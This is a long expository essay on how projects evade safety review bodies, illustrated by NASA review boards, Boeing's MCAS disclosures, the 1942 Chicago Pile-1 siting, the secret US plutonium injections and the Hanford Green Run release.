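# How secret or hurried projects bypass review bodies, and what it does to safety

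## What review bodies do and how projects get past them

In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton let Enrico Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a disused football field at the University of Chicago. Compton did not tell the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins. He later wrote that protocol required him to ask Hutchins, but that "the only answer he could have given would have been—no", according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*.

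Organisations that do dangerous work usually have someone review it first. A *standing review body* is a permanent group with a defined duty to examine a class of decisions before anyone carries them out, such as a safety board, a regulator's evaluation group or a university's governing office. An *approval gate* is a point at which work must stop until a named body has approved it. An *independent check* is an examination by people who do not answer to the project and have their own access to the facts. A *bypass* happens when people carry out a decision within a review body's remit without its informed review, whether through silence, partial information, reclassification or secretly overruling it. People who get approval by leaving out a relevant fact have therefore still bypassed the body that gave it.

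### What a review adds

Each large project at NASA, the American space agency, has a Standing Review Board, typically of 12 to 16 people from inside and outside the agency, none of them on the project's staff. The board examines the project at fixed stages, such as the preliminary and critical design reviews, according to *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. The board's assessment is only advisory and feeds into a "key decision point". NASA (2013) describes these points as gates that every project must pass, where a named official, the Decision Authority, gives or refuses approval.

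A project team cannot do a review body's work for itself, however able its members are. One reason is that delay hurts the team but not a reviewer who works for someone else. In 2015 NASA closed the central office that ran its review boards and gave the job to its mission directorates, which also run the projects. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that directorates could now "grade their own homework". Of 30 board chairs and review managers who answered its survey, 6 reported improper or excessive pressure over whom to put on a board.

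Reviewers also bring knowledge of their own. Compton argued that Hutchins, a lawyer by training, was "in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". That was a fair point about neutron physics, but Hutchins could have asked someone who understood the hazards. Compton also expected him to refuse out of concern for the university's welfare, which was Hutchins's responsibility and required no physics to judge.

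Review bodies also need enough staff and authority to stop a project. Without them, reviewers may see a flaw but be unable to get it fixed. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, told Congress that year that NASA's safety organisation was "on paper, perfect" but had too few people to have much influence. The report of his Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited an earlier inquiry that had found a "silent safety" system at NASA, short of resources, staff, independence and authority.

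### The arithmetic of a second look

A made-up example shows the value of independent review. Suppose a project has 100 serious flaws and its team misses 20 of them. If a reviewer with independent access misses 30% of those 20, the review removes 14 flaws and 6 get past both.

Now suppose that the reviewer sees only the team's own account. A flaw that the team never noticed is not in the account, so the reviewer's misses fall on the same flaws as the team's, and the figure climbs back towards 20. How far it climbs depends on how much of the reviewer's picture comes from the team. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have a standard way to express such a link, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce its five equations to one:

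P(second misses, given that the first missed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the second person's miss rate when the two are independent, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With *k* at 30% and the team's miss rate at 20%, the five levels of the technique give these results.

| Dependence on the team | *a* | Reviewer misses, of what the team missed | Flaws past both, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
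| Zero | 0 | 30% | 6 |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | 6.7 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 8 |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 13 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20 |

The pattern in this table is more reliable than its numbers. Yang and Park point out that the original handbook gave no technical basis for its values of *a*, though engineers have used them for over forty years. Their own estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100%. Each is based on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. The estimates also concern successive tasks by the same operator, which is at best an analogy for a board that checks a team.

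The example so far assumes that somebody acts on whatever the reviewer finds. If managers set aside half of the 14 findings, 7 known flaws remain along with the 6 that nobody saw, for a total of 13, the same as under high dependence.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that 6 is an optimistic figure. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain medicines before giving them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite observational studies in which nurses made the required second check for between about half and nearly all of doses. They also cite an earlier review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Of its three good-quality studies, one found a significant association, one found none, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. One problem is that researchers often count signatures, which don't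 show that the second nurse looked for herself. On the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a "primed" check, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already concluded, had become "performative at best". Nurses lacked the people and the time for more, and some thought a second look at a familiar dose was pointless. A board that examines a new reactor or aircraft doesn't face that sort of repetition, but it can still end up signing off on conclusions it hasn't checked for itself.

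### Five forms of bypass

The simplest way to bypass a review body is not to tell it about the project. Hutchins could not refuse, attach conditions or ask for a second opinion, because he did not know there was a decision to make.

A project may instead tell the body part of the matter, or tell one part of the body. In the United States two separate groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assess a new airliner. One decides whether it is airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, at first only in a sharp high-speed turn. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range of the aircraft. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted in its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), Boeing disclosed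 the change to the airworthiness staff and not to the training group. So it was true that the FAA had been informed, and of no use to the people whose decision turned on the information. (The statement binds Boeing. A jury acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot of all charges in 2022, as an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* notes.)

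The third form, declaring the matter outside the body's remit, appears in the same episode. A Boeing employee asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report because the function lay "outside normal operating envelope". That was a reasonable ground when MCAS worked only in a manoeuvre that no ordinary passenger flight would make, and the group had agreed to it. After MCAS was extended, the claim was false. Disputes about remit are often honest, so this form is hard to recognise from outside. A workable test is whether the body itself was able to decide, knowing the true facts, if the matter fell within its remit.

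In the fourth form, the review takes place, but with too little time or material to work. Under NASA's handbook, projects should give the review board data 100, 60 and 20 days before a review. When the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed people involved in these reviews, 17 of 132 reported refusals or delays when they needed information. Of 125 who answered a broader question, 59 said missing or late material had harmed the quality of a review, and some described rushed or incomplete assessments. The auditors could not verify delivery dates for 53 of 72 reviews because records were inadequate. Most of this may well be ordinary disorganisation. It becomes bypass when the people running the project let the time for review run out, or go ahead before the body can do the examination it is required to do.

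The last form of bypass is to suppress the finding. After the body reaches an unwelcome conclusion, someone softens it, withholds it or secretly overrules it. In the NASA survey, 5 of 23 board chairs said they had felt pressed to change scores or recommendations, most often to tone down the language or the scoring. So did 12 of 109 members, and 7 of 111 members said the pressure came from their own chair. The survey does not show how many gave way. A NASA official who hears the board's objection and openly approves the project anyway has not bypassed the review, because the process allows this and everyone knows who made the decision.

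### Exemptions and missing bodies

Many review systems allow for emergencies, and a lawful exemption can look much like a bypass to someone who sees only that the work went ahead. An official who invokes an exemption tells the body, at once or within a fixed time, that the work is going ahead, whereas a bypass depends on the body not being told. The body gets the whole file, even if late. The official pleads urgency rather than pretending that the matter is somebody else's responsibility. The rules, not the project, set any shorter review timetable in advance. If the official overrides an objection, the objection stays on record beside the official's name. An exemption is usually followed by an *after-the-fact review*, which begins when the decision has been carried out or can no longer easily be reversed. This review can assign responsibility and improve later decisions, but it comes too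 late to stop the original one.

Without records, nobody can tell whether a reviewer with a conflict of interest was authorised to serve. NASA's rules allow such an expert to sit on a review board if the agency issues a waiver, and they require the agency to keep the paperwork on conflicts for six years. When auditors asked for a sample of these records, officials could not produce many of them.

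A project that faced no review body is a different case. Its leaders may have been reckless, but they did not bypass anyone, and the remedy is to create a body. If people avoided an existing body in any of the five ways, they could avoid a second one in the same way. The weak safety organisation that Gehman described falls somewhere between these cases, because it existed but a project could comply with every rule and still receive very little checking.

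### Why projects do it

Three motives recur: secrecy, shortage of time, and the wish to avoid what the procedure would cost. Compton had all of them. The work was a military secret. A strike had delayed the intended site in the Argonne forest, outside the city, and he had predicted a chain reaction by 1 January 1943, in what the scientists believed was a race with Germany. But the reason he gave for not asking Hutchins was the expected refusal, and a refusal is the highest price a procedure can exact. (Whether such a reason can ever justify a bypass is easier to judge once the cases stand side by side.)

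Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA's training group did not accept "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a tablet in a matter of hours. "Level D" training would have required full-flight simulators, which cost millions of dollars each, and would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. One employee wrote that losing Level B would cost Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

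Each motive for bypassing review calls for a different remedy. Giving reviewers security clearances addresses secrecy, and speeding up the procedure addresses a shortage of time, but neither helps when a manager avoids review because they expect the reviewers to say no.

Secrecy also excludes reviewers when nobody has set out to avoid them. The usual way to keep a large secret is *compartmentation*, which limits knowledge of a project to named people who need it for their work. Reviewers don't do that work, so they have no "need to know" unless someone has made review one of the project's tasks. Hutchins had perhaps "some vague notion" of the reactor, according to an expert quoted in WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project’s Work In Chicago?*, and the city's mayor had no information at all. This kind of exclusion is a by-product of a deliberate rule, unlike what the sociologist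 Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation is set up keeps information from those who need it though no one intends to hide anything.

But compartmentation does not explain everyone Compton left out. The S-1 Executive Committee, which oversaw the bomb research for the government, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, were both entitled to know the secret. Compton had told neither of them when he chose the Chicago site, and the committee's discovery of what he was building caused a brief scare, according to *The Manhattan Project*. When project leaders bypass people who already know the secret, they must have some motive other than secrecy.

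### Which cases count

The cases below run from 1942 to 2026 and come from nuclear energy, spaceflight, aviation, internet search and artificial intelligence. In each case, a review body existed or the decision plainly called for one, and the surviving record shows what that body was told. Many suspected bypasses are left out because the only evidence for them is rumour.

The cases are also skewed towards those that came to light. Investigators open a company's files after a crash, and governments declassify papers decades later, usually under pressure. Nobody has a reason to look into a harmless shortcut if the people who took it kept quiet. The proportion of these cases that ended badly therefore doesn't show how dangerous bypassing review is in general. It may be too high or too low, since some harms stay secret as well. The NASA audit partly corrects for this, because its auditors examined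 30 programmes and projects as part of routine oversight, not in response to an accident. They found late data, missing records and some pressure on reviewers in an agency that had rebuilt its review system after losing a shuttle and its crew of seven.

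## The first nuclear reactor, Chicago, 1942

Compton disclosed his decision himself, in his memoir *Atomic Quest*, after it had turned out well. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a rough ball of graphite bricks and uranium, 57 layers high, in a squash court under the stands of Stagg Field. On 2 December 1942 it produced the first controlled, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The experiment tested whether a reactor would work at all. If it did, the government planned to build far larger ones to make plutonium for a bomb.

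### How the pile worked and how it could fail

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. These may split other nuclei, but many escape through the pile's surface or disappear into impurities. The physicists tracked the balance with a reproduction factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A pile that starts with *N*₀ neutrons has, after *n* generations:

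*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows until something stops it if *k* is above 1. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so *k* rises as the pile grows. The pile is "critical" when *k* reaches 1. Inserting rods plated with cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, lowers *k*.

The danger depended on how fast the reaction grew. With *k* at 1.0005, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,400 generations. Without *delayed neutrons*, a generation in graphite would last roughly a thousandth of a second and the power would double every 1.4 seconds, too fast for a man to control with a rod. Delayed neutrons are the roughly 0.65% that the fragments of the nucleus release up to a minute or so after it splits. They stretch the average generation to about 0.08 seconds and the doubling time to about two minutes. (The figures are rounded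 modern values.) Compton wrote that by Fermi's calculations, which he had checked, the power would take "some minutes" to double, leaving "ample time for adjustments", as UChicago News quotes him.

This protection ends once *k* passes about 1.0065, because the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons and the power can double in a fraction of a second. A pile of graphite and natural uranium cannot explode as an atomic bomb does, but a runaway reaction could have overheated it and scattered radioactive material over a crowded part of Chicago. In 1942 people were less sure of the worst case. General Groves later wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that if the pile exploded, "no one knew just how far the danger would extend" (reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the youngest*, 2025).

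### From Argonne to Stagg Field

Compton first planned to build the pile in the Argonne forest, about 25 miles southwest of the city, "where the hazards would be minimized", according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. The S-1 Executive Committee had decided that Argonne would be safer, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports. So when Compton chose Stagg Field, he also reversed a safety decision his overseers had made.

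The Army leased 1,025 acres of the forest in July 1942, according to the Forest Preserves of Cook County. The contractor then ran short of skilled workers and materials, and union members took action over the hiring of non-union labour, according to the encyclopaedia article *Metallurgical Laboratory*. By late October the buildings were clearly not going to be ready until the end of the year, but the pure graphite was arriving sooner than expected. Fermi's group already had a smaller test pile under the stands, and in Groves's account Compton asked why they should wait for Argonne.

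One reason not to wait for Argonne was the fear that Germany was ahead. Germany never got a reactor to work, but nobody in Chicago could have known that. Another reason was Compton's deadline of 1 January 1943, which he would probably have missed if he had waited. His deputy, Norman Hilberry, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)* that Compton had set himself this deadline at a review meeting in Washington in May 1942.

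Another reason, according to Hilberry, was that Compton's group wanted a working pile to show a committee that was comparing the ways of making bomb material. Groves had appointed the committee, under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at the insistence of DuPont, the chemical company that the government wanted to build the plutonium plants. DuPont had doubts about the whole scheme, and one of its executives put the odds of success at no better than one in a hundred. Henry Smyth's official 1945 report, which ORAU reproduces, called it "a dramatic coincidence" that the pile first ran during the committee's appraisal, but Hilberry said it was "no accident".

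The dates only partly support him. Groves appointed the Lewis committee on 18 November, according to OSTI, but Fermi's crews had already begun round-the-clock construction on 16 November. The committee's visit can explain the pace of the last two weeks, but it is unlikely to explain the choice of site unless DuPont's doubts had reached Chicago earlier.

### Who knew, and when

Compton had informed neither Hutchins nor the S-1 Executive Committee, although he was a member of the committee. *The S-1 Committee* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, lists him among its 1942 members, with Harold Urey, Ernest Lawrence, James Conant, Lyman Briggs and Edgar Murphree. He needed no clearance or special channel to consult them.

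The committee learned of the pile in mid-November, judging by the order of events in *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history by F. G. Gosling. On 14 November it endorsed a plan to take the pile method straight to full-scale plants, without a pilot plant. It found out about the pile around that time, before Groves appointed the Lewis committee on 18 November. Fermi's crews had by then either begun stacking bricks or were about to.

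The sources disagree about whether Compton consulted Groves. In Gosling's account, Groves was as uninformed as the committee, and OSTI adds that Compton avoided asking him for fear of rejection. But Groves wrote that he had "serious misgivings" about Compton's suggestion, went over the situation with him and "did not interfere with his plans".

Both versions could be true if the conversation, which Groves does not date, took place after the committee's discovery, because the pile did not run until about two weeks later. Each man also had some reason to remember events as he did. Compton describes making a hard decision alone. Groves presents himself as "the man carrying the ultimate responsibility", and someone in that position would not want to admit that a subordinate had started a reactor in a city without his knowledge. Gosling's version is more likely for October and early November because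 it explains why the discovery caused a scare. If Groves's version is right even for those weeks, Compton did not bypass him but still bypassed Hutchins and the committee.

### The late review

Groves and a group of scientists then spent "several days" examining the matter, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The group included Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the design of the bomb. They concluded that the experiment posed little danger, that the theory behind it was sound, and that the pile would very probably produce plutonium.

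Besides safety, the group had to settle in the same few days whether a pile could yield plutonium at all, which British scientists had just questioned. Gosling does not explain how the group satisfied itself about the danger, or say whether anyone repeated Fermi's calculation of the doubling time.

The reviewers had some independence from Compton, since Lawrence was promoting a rival, electromagnetic method of making bomb material and had nothing to gain by favouring the pile. But every reviewer whom Gosling names worked for the bomb programme and wanted it to move fast. Nobody in the group represented the university or the neighbourhood.

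The review came after the decision had been made but before the pile was dangerous. Until the pile came close to critical, Groves could still have ordered the crews to stop, with the loss of some labour and perhaps a month. That made the review better than most that follow a bypass, which tend to begin after the harm has happened. Compton deserves little credit for it, since it took place only because the committee found out.

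The Lewis committee was made up of engineers and was there to judge production methods, so it did not provide the missing review. Compton briefed it in Chicago on Thanksgiving, before the pile had run, according to a history from the Y-12 nuclear complex. One member, Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, watched the experiment. Groves wrote that Compton picked him because he was the youngest and could talk about it for the most years.

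### The team's own precautions

The physicists had prepared carefully. Before the final pile, they built about thirty that were too small to sustain a reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with the participants. They also ran experiments on the delayed neutrons. On the evening of 1 December, the crew placed the last layer and found that the pile would sustain a reaction with the rods out. They locked the rods in place and waited for Fermi. Because they added no more layers, the pile had little extra material to push *k* far above 1.

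Next day the team had several ways to shut the pile down:

- An electrically driven set of rods would drop in automatically if the neutron count passed a preset level.
- A weighted emergency rod called "Zip" hung from a rope tied to the balcony rail. Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope.
- George Weil moved the last control rod by hand, on Fermi's orders.
- Three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed.

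Fermi approached the critical point in steps. While *k* is below 1, the stray neutrons always present in uranium produce a steady count proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). When *k* goes from 0.990 to 0.995, the count doubles and then levels off, so each level shows how far the pile is from critical. At 10:37 a.m. Weil drew the rod out to the 13-foot mark. Fermi pointed to where the trace on the graph would flatten, and it flattened there. He repeated this several times that day, and each time the count behaved as he had predicted. "If there had been any deviation, he would have stopped it," Hilberry said. At about 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and the trace did not level off. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes and then called for Zip.

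Hilberry expected no new phenomenon when the pile went critical, because a neutron inside it behaves the same way whether the pile is just below critical or just above. He said he had never felt "such a perfect ass" as when he stood there with the axe.

His confidence was reasonable, but most of the precautions relied on people reacting in time. Someone had to notice trouble and then use the axe, the hand-held rod or the cadmium solution. Any of these would have been enough if the power took minutes to double, but none would have worked if it doubled in a second. Only the automatic rods did not depend on human reactions. They had slammed in shortly before lunch because someone had set the trip level too low, an error on the safe side that proved they worked. The safety of the experiment therefore rested largely on the delayed neutrons and on a calculation that Fermi had made and Compton had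 checked. Compton knew enough to check it, but he was also the head of the project and had promised a result by New Year, so the calculation was the obvious thing for an outsider to review.

### Compton's argument

Compton expected Hutchins to refuse. He wrote that asking him would have been "unfair" and that a refusal "would have been wrong", so he took the responsibility himself.

This has some merit. Hutchins would have had to weigh the hazard against a military purpose he knew little about, and telling him would have spread the secret to one more person. If he had refused, the project would have lost about a month.

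But whether a refusal would have been "wrong" depends on whose interests counted. It could have been right for the university and the people living nearby, but wrong for a country at war. Somebody had to choose between those interests, and Compton was badly placed to do it. He would get the credit if the experiment worked, and he could not have made up for the damage if it failed, whatever responsibility he assumed.

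The S-1 committee and Groves were much better placed to judge the plan, since they wanted the bomb and could get the physics examined. When they found out, they took several days and let Compton continue. Building at Stagg Field instead of Argonne saved about a month, but not telling the committee saved a few days at most, unless it would have refused. It might have refused, since it had already judged Argonne safer, and reviewers may be more willing to approve a pile that is under way than one that exists only on paper.

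The physics was very good. Fermi made precise predictions, tested them in small steps and was ready to stop, and every reading agreed with the theory. The decision process was poor, because the head of the project privately overrode a siting decision and told none of the people who could have objected. Good physics does not make up for this, because nobody outside the project could have known the physics was good until someone examined it. Robert Rosner, a physicist at the university, told WBEZ that "today we know that there really was not a risk", but he was less sure that the scientists of 1942 fully understood this, and thought they were "probably taking a chance".

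The safe outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose that before the run an observer thought it equally likely that the chance of disaster was 1% or 10%. A safe run would shift the odds to only about 52:48 in favour of 1%, because even with a 10% risk the run would probably have ended safely. The step-by-step readings were far better evidence that Fermi understood his pile, but he obtained them on the day of the experiment, weeks after Compton had chosen the site.

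The pile reached only half a watt on the first day because Fermi stopped it there. At a doubling time of two minutes, and with nothing to slow the growth, it would have passed eight kilowatts in another 28 minutes. Ten days later the team raised the power to 200 watts, with the pile still under the stands. Early in 1943 workers took the pile apart and rebuilt it in the Argonne forest because, according to Argonne National Laboratory, the experiments were "deemed too dangerous to conduct in a major city".

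## Secret radiation releases and human experiments in the United States, 1945–1997

The Chicago pile led to much larger reactors that made plutonium, and by 1944 chemists were handling a metal whose effects on the body nobody had measured. Over the next five years, doctors working with the American nuclear programme injected plutonium into hospital patients, and the staff of a plutonium factory deliberately released radioactive iodine over farmland in Washington State. Officials kept both secret for decades. In January 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. Its *ACHRE Report*, published in October 1995, is the main source for what happened.

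### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The vial held the laboratory's entire stock of plutonium, 10 milligrams, and he swallowed some. The health director, Louis Hempelmann, pumped his stomach but could not tell how much remained in his body. (In 1995 Mastick reported that he had suffered no ill effects.) Everyone involved knew about the radium dial painters, many of whom had developed a gruesome jaw disease after swallowing radium from their brushes.

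The way to find out how much plutonium a worker had absorbed was to measure what he excreted and work backwards:

amount taken in = amount excreted in a day ÷ share of a dose that people excrete on that day

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people excrete 0.01% of a dose on the fiftieth day. A worker who excretes 0.0002 micrograms that day would have taken in about 2 micrograms. Finding the real percentage required someone who had received a known dose, but the laboratory had data only from animals. By March 1945, the animal data suggested that some workers had taken in nearly 1 microgram or more. Los Alamos soon adopted 1 microgram as its limit.

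Hempelmann recommended giving a hospital patient 1 to 10 micrograms of plutonium. From 1945 to 1947, doctors injected 18 patients and collected their urine and faeces. Eleven were at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The resulting method, with small changes, was still used to protect plutonium workers when the committee reported.

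### Who approved the injections

On 29 March 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, forwarded Hempelmann's recommendation to Stafford Warren, the bomb project's medical director, with his "personal endorsement". All three men worked for the project and had good reason to worry about its workers. The approval chain included no standing review body, so this is not an example of one being bypassed. Hospital custom provided no check either. According to a 1946 letter about the California injections, doctors would probably give them without the patient's knowledge, as was normal for experiments in the hospital.

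People who might have objected lacked the facts. In January 1944 Robert Stone, the health director of the Chicago laboratory, assured a colleague that studies of this kind on humans had long been planned, "although never mentioned in official descriptions of the program". Anyone who relied on those descriptions to supervise the programme would not have known about the studies. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many of the doctors did not know exactly what they were injecting, and compartmentation makes it hard to trace who ordered what. Doctors who did not know what they were injecting could not judge the risk or explain it to their patients.

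The patients themselves could have refused if anyone had asked them properly. In 1974 investigators from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in 1947, examined 16 of the 18 patients' medical charts and found evidence of consent in only one. The Advisory Committee concluded that none of the Rochester patients knew they were in an experiment that could not benefit them. A doctor who said he had injected the Oak Ridge patient, Mr. Cade, reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. In Chicago a doctor recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily for the benefit of the patients", which was misleading because nobody expected any benefit.

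### Secrecy as protection against lawsuits

Hymer Friedell, the project's deputy medical director, recommended in December 1946 that the government release a report on two of the patients. He saw nothing in it that the secrecy rules protected. An AEC declassification officer disagreed in February 1947. He wrote that the report named the places and gave the autopsy findings, and that without documents to cover the legal side it exposed the government to "a devastating lawsuit". The AEC restricted the report again in March.

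A memorandum of 17 April 1947 made this a general policy. O. G. Haywood of the AEC wrote that no document on human experiments should be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such documents should be classified "secret". Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported the text when the committee released it, and noted that officials had said for decades that national security was the only reason for such secrecy. But in July 1947 the heads of biology and health at Argonne, the AEC's laboratory near Chicago, said that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. The Advisory Committee found that the AEC still refused because doctors had given people the material for reasons other than treatment.

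The AEC was drawing up rules for future experiments during the same months. Its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote in April 1947 that an experiment had to offer some prospect of treating the patient, and that two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he called for "informed consent in writing". Doctors had given 17 of the 18 injections before the April letter, and all 17 broke both conditions. The eighteenth patient was almost certainly Elmer Allen of California, since two doctors attested that he had consented after an explanation. The committee still thought it unlikely that anyone had told him the injection could not benefit him.

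These rules also gave officials a reason to keep the old experiments secret. When they wanted criteria for declassifying human experiments in 1947, the AEC's Medical Board of Review, a standing body, named informed consent as one. The AEC then evidently used this criterion to withhold papers on experiments done without informed consent, so the patients with the strongest grounds for complaint were the least likely to learn what had happened. The committee did not specify in its conclusions on secrecy how much the board knew about each injection. The board's criterion applied to the release of papers after the experiments. Wilson's rules for the experiments themselves reached few of the researchers who were supposed to follow them.

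The AEC withheld a full 1950 technical report on the injections from the public until 1971. In 1973 its scientists examined three surviving patients. They did not tell two of the patients the purpose of the examination, and they told Allen's doctor that it concerned Allen's past treatment. In October 1986, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a staff report of the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described the injections and other experiments to the public.

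### Harm to the patients

The danger from the plutonium was cancer ten or twenty years later. Nobody expected it to make the patients ill at once, and apparently it did not. The doctors tried to limit the cancer risk by choosing people who were likely to die before the disease could develop. At Chicago, where the doses were highest, all three patients had terminal illnesses. Elsewhere the selection was less careful. Cade was apparently healthy and in his early fifties, some patients had been misdiagnosed, and a few at Rochester were alive more than twenty years later.

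The committee could not determine whether the injections had physically harmed anyone. At least two survivors and one exhumed patient had slight bone changes of unclear significance. Among 18 people, most of them already ill, one extra cancer would be impossible to identify. The Department of Energy noted that the committee also found no subjects of biomedical experiments whom the government needed to trace to protect their health.

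The committee nevertheless judged the injections unethical, whether or not they caused harm, because doctors had used sick people for the benefit of others and deceived them about it. The best defence is that many doctors in the 1940s experimented on patients without asking, and that the results protected workers from a real danger. The committee accepted both points but replied, convincingly, that the government could have kept the name of the metal secret and still asked for volunteers. Members of the public had written to the AEC offering to take part in such research.

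### The Green Run

Hanford, in Washington State, was the world's first plutonium factory. Workers there dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and radioactive iodine gas escaped up the chimney. By 1949 they normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Scrubbers then removed about 90% of the remaining iodine.

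The Air Force hoped to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the gases they emitted. But on test flights, its instruments could not detect the Hanford plutonium plant from more than two miles away, because the plant had cut its emissions so much. On 25 October 1949, a month after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed to a larger release.

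In the early morning of 3 December, workers processed "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. Iodine-131 decays by half every eight days, so the fuel held about 600 times (2^(74/8)) as much of it as after 90 days of cooling. Leaving the scrubbers off increased the release another tenfold, to roughly 6,000 times that of a normal run with the same fuel. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the chimney, where one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the total release, including other materials, as almost 28,000 curies.

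The plan called for dry weather, a light wind from the west or southwest, and air that would hold the plume aloft and dilute it before it touched the ground. The weather did not meet these conditions, but Jack Healy, of Hanford's Health Instrument Divisions, decided on the evening of 2 December to go ahead anyway. Some people have suggested that the Air Force pressed for the release, but Healy recalled no pressure. The plume hung over the area for several days. Monitoring crews found radioactivity on plants at up to 400 times the permitted long-term concentration, and iodine in animal thyroids at up to about 80 times the limit. The aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away. But a 1952 AEC report on intelligence methods mentioned the Green Run only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument, so the test may not have taught the Air Force much.

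### Which safety bodies knew

The Health Instrument Divisions were responsible for radiation safety at Hanford, and they knew all about the Green Run because they helped carry it out. Their staff took many of the readings, and Healy gave the order to proceed and co-wrote the report on the results, so the divisions could not also act as an independent check. Afterwards Herbert Parker, a Hanford manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible", but wrote that the contamination had come close enough to significant levels for the divisions to "resist a proposed repetition". That judgement was of some use as a review after the fact, but on 2 December Healy already had all the information it required except the size of the error in the weather forecast.

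The AEC also had a Stack Gas Working Group, which first met in mid-1948 to study air pollution from its plants. Because the risks were so uncertain, the group's chairman wrote, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present". The Green Run, a deliberate release with the scrubbers off, plainly contradicted that. AEC representatives attended the planning meeting, but the Advisory Committee's account does not say whether anyone told the group. It is also unclear whether a group set up to study pollution could have blocked a single release. A bypass is therefore possible but not proven. If nobody told the group, then some AEC officials knew about the Green Run while the relevant specialists did not, as happened at the FAA with MCAS.

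Some secret tests were reviewed by outsiders. In May 1949 the Army's Chemical Corps set up a panel of outside experts to examine its secret tests of radiological weapons at Dugway, in the Utah desert. The tests scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over three years. The panel considered hazards to water, food, crops and animals. At its first meeting, four months before the Green Run, it accepted the tests only provisionally, pending safety results from the first two. Members later raised the danger of radioactive dust but agreed that the tests could continue, partly because surveys showed that the contamination covered a limited area.

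The panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was an obvious weakness because he was an enthusiast for radiological weapons and had reported on one of the California plutonium injections. He worried that prospectors with Geiger counters would stumble on the site and that publicity would be "most deleterious to the program". Even so, he had objected to tantalum because it stays radioactive for months, and proposed a form of gold that decays in days. The committee thought the panel as a whole had acted responsibly. The planners of the Green Run could have set up a similar panel by December.

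A review might not have caught the most serious danger, because nobody in 1949 knew that people, especially children, take in most of their radioactive iodine from the milk of cows that graze on contaminated grass. Healy later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known. But reviewers could still have asked what would happen if the weather turned unfavorable, and insisted that someone other than the experimenters decide whether to go ahead.

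### What Hanford's neighbours did not know

The committee accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to stay secret, because the Soviet Union could have hidden its plants better if it had known how the Americans were looking for them. A warning that mentioned only the hazard would have let farmers stay indoors or change what they ate. The committee could not say whether such a warning would have given the purpose away.

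Hanford's officials often kept quiet to protect both military secrets and the site's public image. In 1946 two security agents took the biologist Karl Herde to nearby farms and introduced him as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. He held a radiation detector to the animals' throats while the farmers weren't looking. Herde recalled that news of an iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", and that some of the findings might have had military significance. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Hanford published no figures or warning for many years, partly to avoid a public reaction and partly because the figures could have revealed how much plutonium it made.

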